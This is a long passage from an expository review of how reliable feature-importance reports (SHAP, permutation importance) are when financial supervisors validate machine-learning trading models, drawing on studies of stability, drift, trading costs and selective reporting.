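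The number of retrainings a firm needs depends on how frequent a change in the ranking it wants to rule out. Suppose twelve-month momentum ranks first every time. After five retrainings, the firm can say with 95% confidence only that momentum would lose first place less than about 45% of the time. After 20, the limit falls to about 14%, and reaching 5% takes 59. Comparing every pair of runs adds no evidence, because the 190 pairs formed from 20 runs reuse the same results, with each run appearing in 19 pairs.

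The blocks in step 3 must be long enough to preserve the links between neighbouring observations. Wu (2026), in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, resampled whole days because card transactions on the same day are related. For a model that forecasts returns over 20 trading days, whole quarters would be more suitable, with all the stocks for each date kept together. Ten years of data contain only 40 quarters, so the ranges may be wide, but they will reflect the uncertainty more accurately than ranges from shuffling individual stocks.

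The simplest range for a feature's rank leaves out the highest and lowest 5% of its ranks. This works for a feature chosen in advance, but people usually pick out the top features after seeing the ranking. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) therefore constructs intervals that have a 95% chance of all being correct at once, whichever features the reader picks. These intervals can be very wide. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) warns that correcting for every pair of features makes real differences much harder to detect, especially when there are many features. A firm can avoid much of this problem by scoring clusters of features or by stating beforehand the few comparisons it will make.

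If the firm trades on the average forecast of several models, it should compute feature importance for that average. In experiments reported in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026), this gave steadier rankings than computing importance for each model separately and averaging the scores.

There is no agreed pass mark for any of these measures. Hwang and colleagues call a feature stable if it ranks in the top three in at least four of five runs, but only as an illustration. The standard should depend on the claim. If a firm says momentum is one of its three main features, it needs to show how often momentum ranks in the top three, and the rank correlation across all features is almost irrelevant.

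### Separating new data from a new model

Suppose twelve-month momentum accounts for 40% of total SHAP importance when a firm's March model is applied to March's stocks. By September the firm has retrained the model, and momentum's share is 22% on September's stocks. To find out why, the validator runs the March model on September's stocks and gets 36%. Four percentage points of the fall therefore come from the new stocks and 14 from the new model.

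Those 14 points may still be noise. If retraining on the old data with other seeds produces shares between 20% and 45%, a share of 22% is not unusual. If the shares stay between 34% and 38%, the additional months of data have probably changed what the model learned.

Wu did a similar comparison over 21 months of artificial card transactions. With a model trained once, on the first three months, the ranking stayed almost the same, and Kendall's tau (another rank correlation) between the first month and any later one never fell below 0.97. When Wu retrained the model every month, tau fell as low as 0.71, so most of the change in the ranking came from retraining.

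The ranking also changed more for fraudulent transactions than for transactions overall. With the fixed model, the average monthly change in the explanations was 0.012 for all transactions and 0.057 for fraudulent ones, on a scale where zero means no change. Wu concludes that a stable overall result can hide changes in the cases that matter most. This is plausible, but sample size probably explains some of the gap. Wu used 2,000 transactions a month for the overall figure but only 258 to 592 frauds. The overall figure rose to 0.017 with 1,000 transactions, and if that trend continued, it would be roughly 0.027 with 400. A trading firm should still check the 50 stocks it buys and the 50 it sells short separately from the other 400, but compare them with random groups of the same size.

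### What two similar years can show

Rao and Rojas (2025), in *Predicting Market Troughs*, use similar rankings in two successive years as evidence that a model is robust. Their model estimates the probability that the American stock market is at a major low point, using features such as volatility and the gap between risky and safe interest rates. They trained it on data up to June 2023 and tested it on the next two years. SHAP importance was much the same in both test years, so they concluded that the relationships the model had learned were still valid.

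The comparison can't show whether the features signalled the same thing in both years. Rao and Rojas did not retrain the model between the two years, and its score is a weighted sum of the features. Before the software converts that score into a probability, a feature's SHAP importance is its fixed weight multiplied by its typical distance from the background average. The calculation doesn't use what happened to the market afterwards. If wide interest-rate gaps had signalled a low point in the first year and the opposite in the second, the two charts could still have been identical.

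The charts do show that the features varied by similar amounts in both years, so the model's output depended on them to a similar extent. This is useful evidence about the inputs, but it doesn't show whether the model still works. Even the inputs may have changed in ways that a ranking doesn't reveal. *CredWise* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.9959 between the SHAP rankings of a credit model in 2017 and 2018, although the distribution of one important input had shifted noticeably. The paper warns that this result doesn't establish stability in future conditions.

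Rao and Rojas also tracked the model's forecast error, which does depend on outcomes. The error was close to zero most of the time and rose sharply around the two low points in the test period, one in each year. Because the event is so rare, a model can easily achieve a low error in calm months, and two events are too few to show whether any particular feature still works.

### Telling drift from noise

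To detect a change in how features relate to returns, a validator has to use the returns. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, ran a comparable test on card payments, using fraud labels in place of returns, and compared an early period with four later ones. In each later period, between 54% and 70% of the features had changed distribution. Ozechi then trained a classifier to tell which period a payment came from, and checked whether it did better when it was also given the fraud labels. The labels should have helped if the link between the features and fraud had changed, but they helped no more than chance would allow, based on 200 repeats of the test with shuffled data. A fraud model trained on the early period also showed no significant loss of accuracy in the later periods.

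So the inputs had changed, but there was no sign that their relationship with fraud had changed. Ozechi also found that explanations made for the old model described the retrained model less accurately than new explanations did. A firm should therefore produce a new report after each retraining, even if the market seems unchanged.

A trading firm could run the same kind of test on returns, or calculate permutation importance separately for each period. If shuffling a feature used to make forecasts worse and now makes them better, its relationship to the target may have reversed. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) proposes a formal test of this kind, which uses the model's loss to detect drift and identify the features involved.

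Returns are so noisy that a change in one feature's predictive power is hard to detect. If a feature's correlation with returns falls from 0.03 to zero between two periods, each period needs about 8,900 independent observations for the difference to reach two standard errors, far more than a year of market data is likely to provide. If the whole model's correlation falls from 0.063 to zero, about 2,000 in each period are enough. A validator can therefore usually tell that the whole model has stopped working long before identifying which feature is responsible. Until then, a test that finds no drift in a single feature is weak evidence that the feature still works.

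## Whether the features a model relies on are the ones that make money

A feature can strongly affect a model's forecasts and add nothing to the firm's profit. The forecasts may be accurate mainly for stocks that cost too much to trade, or the feature may change so fast that trading costs use up the gains. Most studies of feature importance in return forecasting measure only the effect on forecasts. The few that also measure profit produce a noticeably different list of important features.

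### The features that best predict stock returns

The usual starting point is the study by Gu and colleagues, who scored each feature by setting it to zero for every stock and measuring how much the model's R-squared fell. They had ranked stocks on each characteristic every month and scaled the ranks to between −1 and 1, so zero represents the median stock. The method resembles shuffling, except that every stock gets the same typical value. Their second score was the sum of the forecast's squared gradients with respect to the feature. For tree ensembles, whose forecasts change in steps, they used split importance instead.

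Price trends ranked first, including the momentum of the stock and of its industry, and short-term reversal (the tendency of recent winners to fall back). Liquidity ranked second, including the company's market value, the dollar volume of trading in its shares and the bid-ask spread. The third group contained volatility and beta, which measures how strongly a stock moves with the market. All the models produced very similar rankings.

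So the ranking does not depend much on the type of model. The agreement is weaker evidence about the market, because every model was trained on the same stocks and years, and a coincidence in those data could appear in all of them. Two later studies have the same limitation. *Significance of predictors* ranks 166 published characteristics by SHAP and also finds that momentum and trading-based features predict best. In *How well do machine learning models in finance work* (2025), permutation importance, SHAP and LIME all identify 36-month momentum as important. Their agreement rules out a quirk of one method, but the result could still come from a coincidence in the data.

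Hindsight also affects which features are on the list. Gu and colleagues took their 94 stock characteristics from published research, and they note that researchers have presumably tried many others that failed and went unreported. An investor in 1987 could not have known which ones would succeed. Li, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Machine Learning in the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, built strategies from a broad set of company fundamentals instead of known successes. These strategies still made money, but significantly less than earlier studies had reported, especially when larger companies had more weight.

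### Splitting currency forecasts into parts

A feature ranking doesn't show interactions. *Beyond the Black Box* (Li, Turkington and Yazdani, 2020) measured them separately in models that forecast monthly returns on pairs of ten major currencies. The models used five features: the gap between two countries' interest rates, the exchange rate's distance from fair value, its trend over the past year, the gap between the two stock markets' returns, and turbulence, which measures how unusual recent currency movements were.

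The method has four steps:

1. Give every observation the same interest-rate gap, leave the other features alone and average the model's forecasts. Repeating this for other gaps produces a curve.
2. Fit a straight line to the curve. The line's average distance from its own mean is the linear effect.
3. Measure the average distance between the curve and the line. This is the nonlinear effect.
4. Vary two features together and subtract their two separate curves. What remains is their interaction.

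The linear effects had almost the same relative sizes in a random forest, a boosted-tree model and a neural network. The strongest interaction in all three was between the interest-rate gap and turbulence. The models favoured currencies with high interest rates in calm markets, a strategy called the carry trade, but favoured those with low rates in very turbulent markets. An ordinary importance score would rank the interest-rate gap highly but would not show that its effect changes direction.

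The researchers also simulated portfolios based on the forecasts. The table shows annual return divided by volatility:

| Model | Training period, 1990–2015 | Test period, 2016 to March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Random forest | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Boosted trees | 1.24 | 0.99 |
| Neural network | 1.08 | 0.95 |

The boosted trees' lead over the regression shrank from 0.54 in training to 0.05 in the test. Li, Turkington and Yazdani suggest mild overfitting as one reason. With only 39 months of test data, each ratio has a standard error of about 0.55, so the test cannot show that the interactions were worthless. But a validator who saw only the training results would probably have credited the interactions with profits that did not continue.

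### Small companies and harmful features

Jo and Kim studied which company characteristics add economic value to machine-learning portfolios. They warn against importance scores calculated on the training data, as Gu and colleagues' were. They also found that microcaps, the smallest listed companies, dominate conventional models, which inflates the reported returns and concentrates the gains in shares that are costly to trade. They therefore consider it essential to exclude microcaps.

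Gu and colleagues' results partly support this. Their best network was more accurate for the 1,000 largest companies, with an R-squared of 0.70%, than for the 1,000 smallest, with 0.45%, so its accuracy did not come only from tiny companies. Profit depended much more on company size. A portfolio based on a similar network, with four hidden layers instead of three, had a Sharpe ratio of 1.35 when larger companies had more weight and 2.45 when all companies had equal weight. Their importance score also counts each stock equally. The data contained more than 6,200 stocks in an average month, so the 1,000 largest made up less than a sixth of the observations used to rank the features.

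A firm that trades only large companies could therefore have an importance report that mostly describes stocks it never buys. The validator can avoid this by recalculating the scores on only the stocks the firm is allowed to trade, weighting each stock by the size of the firm's usual position.

In Jo and Kim's out-of-sample tests, liquidity and risk signals mattered most, whereas price trends came first in the ranking by Gu and colleagues. Some predictors had negative importance and consistently made performance worse. Removing them improved risk-adjusted returns.

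A firm that wants to drop harmful features has to distinguish them from unlucky ones. Suppose 20 of a model's features have no long-run effect on its Sharpe ratio, but in any given period luck makes half of them add 0.05 each and the other half subtract 0.05 each. Dropping the ten that looked harmful would raise the Sharpe ratio for that period by 0.5, but the gain would be due to luck. The firm should therefore measure the improvement on a later period.

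### Following a feature from position to profit

Trading costs can turn a useful forecast into a loss. Jensen, Kelly and colleagues (2023) found that portfolios built from machine-learning forecasts without regard to costs rely too much on "fleeting small-scale characteristics" and earn poor returns after costs. Their alternative learns the portfolio weights directly, with costs included, and provides a measure they call economic feature importance. Corporate bonds trade infrequently, and Dickerson, Nozawa and Robotti (2024) estimated in *The Low Frequency Trading Arms Race* that even the latest machine-learning strategies for these bonds had zero or negative returns after costs and after adjusting for exposure to the bond market.

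In *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios*, Liang, Zohren and Cucuringu (2026) measured the effect of costs feature by feature. They simulated daily trading in 346 large American stocks from 2006 to 2024. For each stock, they removed the part of its return that five market-wide factors explain. The strategy bets that the accumulated remainder, called the residual, will go back to its usual level. A boosted-tree model and a neural network each converted 18 features directly into position sizes.

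The researchers assumed that trading costs 5 basis points, or 0.05% of the amount traded. The network traded an average of 26.7% of the portfolio's value each day. Over 252 trading days, this cost 0.267 × 0.05% × 252 = 3.4% a year, which reduced the network's annual return from 6.0% to 2.65% and its Sharpe ratio from 1.31 to 0.58. The tree model traded half as much, and its Sharpe ratio fell from 1.02 to 0.62, which put it ahead of the network after costs.

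To find each feature's part in these results, Liang and colleagues carried its attribution through five steps:

1. Use SHAP to divide each stock's position among the features every day.
2. Convert these contributions into the shares actually held, including those that hedge the five factors, and scale them to a constant portfolio size.
3. Compare each feature's contribution with the previous day's. If it moved in the same direction as the trade, the feature added to turnover.
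4. Multiply the feature's part of each position by the stock's return, add up the results and subtract the cost of the turnover it caused.
5. Combine its effects on average return and volatility into an effect on the Sharpe ratio.

The formula for the last step uses daily figures:

contribution to the Sharpe ratio = √252 × (contribution to average return × volatility − average return × contribution to volatility) ÷ volatility²

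Suppose momentum accounts for holding 2% of the portfolio in one stock on Monday and 5% on Tuesday, so the firm buys another 3%. If the stock then rises 1%, momentum has earned 0.05% of the portfolio, and the purchase has cost only 0.0015%. A feature that changes sharply from day to day can cause turnover of 30% every day across all the stocks. This costs 0.015% a day, or 3.8% a year, and the feature has to earn that much to break even.

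The tree model based its positions mainly on how far the residual was from its usual level and on the estimate of that level. Yet that estimate reduced the model's Sharpe ratio more than any other feature, even before trading costs. In the network, 13 of the 18 features raised the Sharpe ratio before costs, but only 6 did after costs. The latest residual and the forecast of the next one both helped before costs, but they caused so much trading that they became the two most harmful features after costs. A supervisor who read only a SHAP ranking of the position sizes would not have learned how the features affected the Sharpe ratio.

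### How reliable the profit attributions are

Liang and colleagues checked their method against Shapley values for the Sharpe ratio itself, which they estimated by setting different groups of features to their averages and recalculating the portfolio's performance. Comparing the two sets of numbers for each feature in each year, they found a correlation of about 0.76 for the tree model and 0.90 for the network. At 0.76, one set accounts for 58% of the variation in the other, which is enough to find the largest contributors but not to rank similar ones. Both calculations also use the same returns, so a feature that was merely lucky would look valuable in both.

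Another problem is that Liang and colleagues interpret each contribution as the effect of slightly strengthening or weakening a feature, but the SHAP values in the first step compare the actual input with a reference. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that such attributions may not reveal the effect of a small change. The check does not resolve this problem, because its Shapley values also measure what happens when features are removed completely.

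Liang and colleagues then tested whether each feature's contribution in each year differed from zero. They had 278 feature-years for the tree model and 342 for the network. At the 5% level, chance alone would make about 5% of them significant, half in each direction:

| Model | Significantly positive | Significantly negative | Expected by chance in each direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, before costs | 13 | 15 | 7 |
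| Boosted trees, after costs | 11 | 15 | 7 |
| Neural network, before costs | 16 | 8 | 9 |
| Neural network, after costs | 10 | 23 | 9 |

The researchers describe the total as approximately 10%, although it was only 7% for the network before costs. This is more than chance would usually produce, but chance could account for about half of the significant results in three of the rows and about 70% in the other. After costs, the network had 10 significantly positive contributions, compared with the 9 expected by chance. There is decent evidence that some of the network's features lost money, but almost none that any particular feature made money in a particular year.

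The contributions to profit also changed from year to year. Liang and colleagues compared each feature's contribution in the year used to choose the model's settings with its contribution in the following trading year. For turnover, the median correlation was 0.94 for the tree model and 0.99 for the network. For the Sharpe ratio after costs, it was 0.31 and 0.22. In a typical year, about 56% of the features' contributions to the Sharpe ratio kept the same sign, compared with 50% expected by chance. A firm can therefore predict much more reliably which features will make it trade than which will make it money.

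### Using the attributions to adjust the model

Liang and colleagues also used the attributions to change the strategy without retraining the models. Each year they multiplied every feature by a number between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on whether it had recently raised or lowered the Sharpe ratio after costs. In the accumulated version, they multiplied each year's number by those of earlier years, up to a limit of 3, so a feature with several bad years gradually lost its influence. They also tried averaging the multipliers across the two models. The table shows Sharpe ratios after costs:

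| Multipliers | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Latest year | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Accumulated | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Latest year, averaged across models | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Accumulated, averaged across models | 0.76 | 0.78 |

All eight adjusted portfolios did better than the originals. The improvement was statistically significant in seven cases, though in one of them only at the 10% level.

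The network's improvement came from lower trading costs. Accumulated multipliers cut its daily turnover from 26.7% to 13.0%, while its Sharpe ratio before costs fell from 1.31 to 1.15. This fits the finding that turnover is the predictable part. A simpler rule, such as moving only halfway to the desired position each day, might have saved as much, but Liang and colleagues compare their results only with the unadjusted models. For the best version of the tree model, the Sharpe ratio before costs rose from 1.02 to 1.17, with slightly more trading. This is better evidence that the attributions contained information about returns, although that version was the best of four tested on the same history.

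The method leaves the model's weights and thresholds unchanged, so adopting it would not appear in a record of retraining. But the model may receive inputs up to three times their usual size and trade quite differently. This counts as a material change under ESMA's briefing, so the firm should test the adjusted model before using it, which adds to its validator's work.

### When agreement with theory is evidence

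Firms can also defend a model by arguing that its most important features make economic sense. Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk make this argument in *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) for boosted trees that forecast the prices of five cryptocurrencies three seconds ahead. The coins range from Bitcoin to one that was 100th by market value in January 2022, when the data begin.

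The features with the highest SHAP importance were similar for every coin: the imbalance between buy and sell orders, the bid-ask spread, and the distance of recent trades from the middle price. A surplus of buy orders raised the forecast, but by less and less as the surplus grew. Wide spreads went with weaker forecasts. Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk relate these patterns to theories in which one-sided trading reveals what better-informed traders know.

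The match makes it less likely that the models had learned from a data error, which probably would not produce such sensible curves for five coins. But it is weak evidence for the theory. The researchers had picked the features because theory suggested them, so whichever feature came first would have had theoretical support. They initially suggested that a wide spread might foreshadow price movements. The models instead made weaker forecasts when spreads were wide, and the researchers found this consistent with theory too. The five coins also traded on the same exchange over the same years, so they are not five independent tests.

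Another of their tests was more demanding. If a price can move only in large steps, or ticks, it cannot adjust gradually, so order imbalance should be more informative about the next move. Imbalance did have larger SHAP values for coins with relatively large ticks. Five coins are too few to prove much, but the researchers also checked the mechanism without SHAP, using another coin whose ticks were ten times as large in one market as in a second. Order imbalance in the first market had a correlation of 0.94 with the position of the second market's price within the first market's spread. The prediction could easily have failed, so its success is much stronger evidence than a plausible ranking.

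The stable rankings did not lead to consistent profits. One simulated strategy, which traded immediately at the available prices, beat holding the coin by a statistically significant margin for three coins, but not for Bitcoin or Litecoin. A second strategy used the same forecasts but posted orders and waited for others to accept them, and none of its results were significant. Both simulations ignore delays, a serious omission when the forecast covers three seconds. During the crash of 10 October 2025, the first strategy sold Bitcoin short and made money. The second lost heavily because sellers kept accepting its posted buy orders as the price fell. No one could have predicted this difference from the importance scores, because they describe the forecasts, which both strategies shared.

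The scores did help identify another danger, the model's sensitivity to large orders. During the crash, a single large buy order sharply raised the model's forecast, and the model immediately traded on that forecast. A supervisor who knows that a model relies mainly on order imbalance can ask how it would respond to fake orders.

A match with theory is stronger evidence that a pattern is real when fewer coincidences would also match. Suppose a validator thinks a pattern is equally likely to be real or a coincidence, and that 90% of real patterns fit a theory. If people look for the theory after finding the pattern, perhaps 80% of coincidences will also fit one, and a match raises the probability that the pattern is real from 50% to only 53%. If the developer wrote down in advance which way the effect should go and where it should be strongest, perhaps 25% of coincidences would match, and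 a match would raise the probability to 78%.

People can easily find a theory to explain a pattern after seeing it. With momentum, they can say that investors reacted slowly to good news if past winners keep rising, or that investors overreacted if past winners fall back. The leading features in the study by Gu and colleagues include one based on each pattern. The currency models' reversal of the carry trade in turbulent markets also agreed with earlier research, but that research dates from 2010 and drew on some of the same years as the models' training data. The years after 2015 were a fairer test, and the models that had learned the reversal then did hardly better than a regression that could not represent it.

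For the stock-ranking model, the developer might expect stocks with wide spreads to earn more because investors want compensation for the cost of selling them. If so, the effect should weaken as trading gets cheaper. The validator can test this prediction on data from after the developer wrote it down.

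## How an importance report can mislead its reader

People who read importance reports can easily explain away a strange result. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they had changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made 38-year-olds look unusually likely to earn that much. Only four participants noticed. Another looked at the spike in the chart and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

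On average, the participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Only three noticed that education appeared in the data twice under different names, which splits its importance between two features.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with rearranged feature names, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, so they had not ignored the charts completely. But both groups rated the model about equally ready for use. A firm therefore can't assume that a trained person who has read a report has also checked it. It could test its validators by occasionally planting an error in a practice report.

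A simpler model does not necessarily solve the problem. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people without special training estimated apartment prices, most with a model's help. The model was a linear regression with two or eight features, and only some participants saw its formula. Those who saw the two-feature formula were better at predicting the model's forecasts, but they did not follow its good forecasts more closely.

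In the first two experiments, people who saw a formula were also worse at correcting a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers pointed out which apartments were unusual. People who saw a formula also corrected mistakes better in an experiment that asked for their own estimate before they saw the model. Validators are more expert than these participants, and an importance chart is not a formula, but both remedies take little effort. A report can mark stocks with unusual combinations of features, and before opening the report, a validator can write down the ranking they expect.

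### Mistaking importance for cause, direction or skill

A feature can cause a model's forecast without causing the return it predicts. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a medical model whose inputs include patients' ages but not whether they smoke. An explanation of its diagnosis might give age as the reason for a disease that smoking caused.

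The stock-ranking model could have the same problem with company size, which is not one of its features. If small companies earn higher returns and also have wide spreads, the model will learn to favour wide spreads, and the spread will get a high importance score. If new trading rules then narrow the spreads of small companies, the model will rank those stocks lower, even though their expected returns have not changed. A validator can check whether the spread still forecasts returns among companies of similar size, but this test rules out only size as a hidden cause.

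An importance score also has no direction. A reader who learns that momentum ranks first may assume that the firm buys past winners, but the model could be selling them. Attributions do have signs, but these are easy to misread because a feature's sign can differ between predictions. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, explained a credit model's predictions for 100 loan applicants. Income raised the predicted risk for some and lowered it for others, and the more common sign applied to only 53%. Pratama and Tseng call this close to a coin flip and take it to indicate instability.

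A negative SHAP attribution for momentum may mean only that the stock has less momentum than average, not that more momentum lowers the model's prediction. This is because SHAP compares each case with an average. In a credit model, for example, even if a higher income always lowered the predicted risk, applicants with low incomes would have positive attributions for income and those with high incomes negative ones. To see the direction of the effect in a trading model, the reader needs a chart that plots each stock's attribution against its momentum.

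Sometimes a feature's effect has no single direction, as with the currency models that favoured high interest rates only in calm markets. To test how much such interactions matter, *InstaSHAP* (2025) proposes that the developer train a second model with a separate curve for each feature and no interactions. If the second model is as accurate as the original, SHAP explanations are generally trustworthy for those data. Models of stock returns may often fail this test. In the study by Gu and colleagues, a model with separate curves and no interactions had a much lower R-squared than the tree ensembles and networks.

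A third mistake is to treat a clear ranking as proof that the model can forecast. Bordt and colleagues trained one model on real breast cancer diagnoses and another on random ones. The first classified about 96% of new cases correctly and the second about 36%, but their SHAP charts for individual patients were hard to tell apart. The researchers had scaled every chart to the same total, which removed any difference in overall size that might have distinguished them. Firms do the same when they report importance as percentage shares. A model that has learned only noise will still have a top feature, and that feature's share may be large. A report should therefore give the model's out-of-sample accuracy next to the ranking.

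### What finance professionals want from an explanation

For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 people who had worked with AI in finance and asked them to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed, and to explain their rankings. The interviewees generally treated accuracy and compliance as conditions that any system must meet. Cost and speed limited what was practical, and ease of understanding often determined whether colleagues would use a system.

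One developer presented SHAP charts to a business team that was used to regression coefficients. The team could not understand the charts, so the developer translated them by hand into a few categories, such as linear and inverse effects. Another interviewee said explainability was mostly for the regulator. The sample included banks, AI vendors and consultancies but no trading desks, where speed would probably matter more.

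Evite and colleagues contrast the developer's experience with an experiment by Sabharwal and colleagues, in which SHAP explanations increased finance managers' trust. But greater trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) warns that data scientists who have spent a long time on a model are more inclined to accept an explanation that fits what they already believe.

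### Written reasons for stock forecasts

Some firms now use language models to turn SHAP values into prose. In *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested this with a boosted-tree model that forecast monthly returns on American stocks from 30 features. The language model had to describe how each feature's share of SHAP importance had changed over six months.

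To measure faithfulness, the researchers made the language model list its factual claims in a fixed format alongside the text, each with a code for the evidence behind it. Software then checked every claim against that evidence. The results for the largest language model depended heavily on how much of the arithmetic the researchers had done for it:

| What the language model received | Claims that matched the evidence | Correct trends | Correct comparisons between features |
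|---|---|---|---|
| Six months of importance scores | 69.6% | 34.0% | 52.5% |
| The same, plus calculated changes and trends | 90.3% | 99.0% | 57.3% |
| The same, plus a list of which features had overtaken others | 99.6% | 93.1% | 100% |

The 99.6% score applies to the list of claims, not to the prose that people read. The researchers partially checked the prose by giving 400 of the texts to a different language model, which correctly identified the trend of the main feature in 399. It rated the texts only about 2 out of 5 for combining the evidence into an interpretation. Since ordinary software had already calculated the trends and comparisons, a firm could get much of the same benefit from a fixed template with blanks for the numbers.

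Kim and colleagues also tried adding historical comparisons. Their software found past months in which the importance scores had changed in a similar way, and the text described what the market did next. Ten people with an interest in investing rated these texts at 3.62 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.16 for texts without the comparisons. With only 20 ratings of each version, the difference could be due to chance. The comparisons also had almost no predictive value. Forecasts of the next month's market return based on the similar periods were off by 4.00 percentage points on average, compared with 4.04 for periods chosen at random. Readers may therefore prefer texts with comparisons that would hardly help them to invest.

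A written explanation can also contradict its own evidence. Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model the four main attributions, with their signs, for a loan applicant who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount. They told it to explain the 94% predicted risk of default. The language model wrote that the applicant's age, income and plan to start a venture all raised the risk, but all three had negative attributions, and age was not among the four features it had received. It also left out the size of the loan, which had by far the largest attribution. This is a single case with a weak language model, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

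Pratama and Tseng propose three automatic checks that would have caught these errors:

1. Every feature in the text was in the evidence.
2. Each effect has the right direction.
3. The text mentions the most important feature.

A text can pass all three checks and still mislead. A sentence that calls momentum the main reason for a trade leaves out how close the second-ranked feature was in importance, how much the ranking varies between runs and which background data the firm used. A table of attributions with ranges would include most of this.

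Good prose may also make readers less suspicious. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used language models both to write explanations of weekly forecasts of a household's electricity use and to act as the readers. In four experiments, the explanations did not significantly improve the readers' accuracy. In a fifth, the researchers distorted some of the input data so that the forecasts became unreliable. Readers who saw only the numbers flagged 30% of these forecasts, while readers who also saw a written explanation flagged 15%.

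The readers with explanations also raised fewer false alarms about normal forecasts, 1.7% compared with 5%. The explanations may therefore have made them more willing to accept any forecast, rather than worse at telling good forecasts from bad. This is still a serious problem for a supervisor, because a missed failure usually does more harm than a false alarm. People might react differently from language models. The evidence on confidence is also weaker. Explanations written for a different week raised the readers' average confidence from 3.81 to 3.90 out of 5, and the correct ones raised it to 3.95.

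### When the author wants a particular answer

These misreadings can happen even when everyone is honest. Bordt and colleagues consider cases where the provider and the reader of an explanation have opposed interests, such as a bank that has rejected a loan application and an applicant who wants to contest the decision. The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the background data and, to some extent, the model.

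The choice of comparison group and the choice of model can each change the explanation. In one example from Bordt and colleagues, comparing a person with their own group instead of the whole population moved almost all the credit from one feature to another. In another, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions about diabetes patients, but their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even where the predictions agreed. All of these choices are defensible because there is no accepted standard for a correct explanation. A bank can therefore pick the explanation that suits it, and an applicant can't prove it wrong. Bordt and colleagues conclude that such explanations are unsuitable when interests conflict. Developers can also deliberately build models that produce misleading explanations, but the argument doesn't depend on this.

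A trading firm that wants approval for its model is in a similar position to the bank. Suppose the firm says that its model relies mainly on momentum. Any one report has a 90% chance of supporting this claim if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. If the firm had no chance to select the report, a supervisor who starts out 50% confident in the claim should be 90% confident after seeing one favourable report.

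Now suppose the firm produces 24 reports by combining four methods, three sets of background data and two periods, and shows the supervisor only the best one. Even if the claim is false, the chance of at least one favourable report is 1 − 0.9²⁴ = 92%, so the supervisor's confidence should rise only from 50% to 52%. This calculation treats the reports as independent. They would really be related, so showing only the best one would be less misleading, but the supervisor can't know how much less.

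Bordt and colleagues' argument concerns explanations of single decisions about people. A precise question about a whole model leaves the firm much less freedom in how it answers. If a supervisor asks how much less accurate the March model becomes on large companies in 2025 when all its momentum features are shuffled together, the answer is the same whoever calculates it, apart from random variation. This limits the firm only if the supervisor chooses the question, since the firm could otherwise choose one whose answer suits it.

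Firms and supervisors also deal with each other for years, unlike most loan applicants and banks. Bordt and colleagues accept that someone who explains a model within a long relationship has a reason to be truthful, because a false explanation would make the other party trust them less later. But this deters a firm from giving false explanations only if the supervisor has a reasonable chance of discovering them.

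The remaining disagreement is whether explanations are useful once the examiner can run the model. Bordt and colleagues think they become redundant, since the examiner can test the model's behaviour directly. But an examiner facing a model with 1,000 features needs to know where to start, and calculating permutation importance is one way of testing behaviour. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, but consider it essential that the examiner designs and runs them. They therefore object mainly to who produces the scores.

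### Safeguards against selective reporting

Before calculating any scores for the report, the firm should write down the model version, the type of score, the measure of error, the background data, the stocks, the period, the feature groups and the number of runs. It is better still if the supervisor makes these choices. If the supervisor picks the period and background data after the firm has submitted its final model, the firm can't have chosen a model because it looks good under those settings.

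The firm should also disclose every run. Developers have good reasons to try many analyses while building a model. A validator doesn't need to study them all, but does need to know how many there were and whether the reported one is typical. Software can record the runs automatically, but a developer could still experiment on another computer, so even a record that looks complete protects the reader less than choosing the settings does.

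Finally, the validator needs direct access to the model. If the report states that the model does not use the bid-ask spread, the validator can alter the spread for a few hundred stocks and see whether any forecast changes. The firm may have to secure this access in the contract if the model comes from an outside vendor. A supervisor with few technical staff could send the validator a list of stocks with altered spreads and watch the test. Bordt and colleagues warn that even full access to code and data leaves room for manipulation and that a thorough examination takes considerable staff and resources.

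Even with these safeguards, a developer can still train 25 equally accurate models and choose the one whose importance ranking looks best. That ranking does describe the model the firm trades with, but it may change the next time the model is retrained.

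## Deciding what to accept, and what other checks to require

Even an honest and stable importance report answers only some of a supervisor's five questions about a trading model. The scores are most useful for identifying the model's inputs and least useful for judging its effect on the market:

| Question | What importance scores can show | Other evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs does the model use? | How heavily one version relied on each group of features, on stated data | Direct tests of the inputs |
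| Is there a sound economic reason for its forecasts? | Which features need a reason | An interpretable benchmark and results on later data |
| Has it changed since approval? | A shift in reliance, if it is larger than the usual noise | A change log and a comparison of both versions' forecasts |
| How will it behave in new conditions? | Very little, because the scores describe past data | Stress scenarios |
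| Could its orders disrupt or manipulate the market? | Almost nothing | Order monitoring, pre-trade limits and the ability to stop trading |

### Testing inputs and reasons

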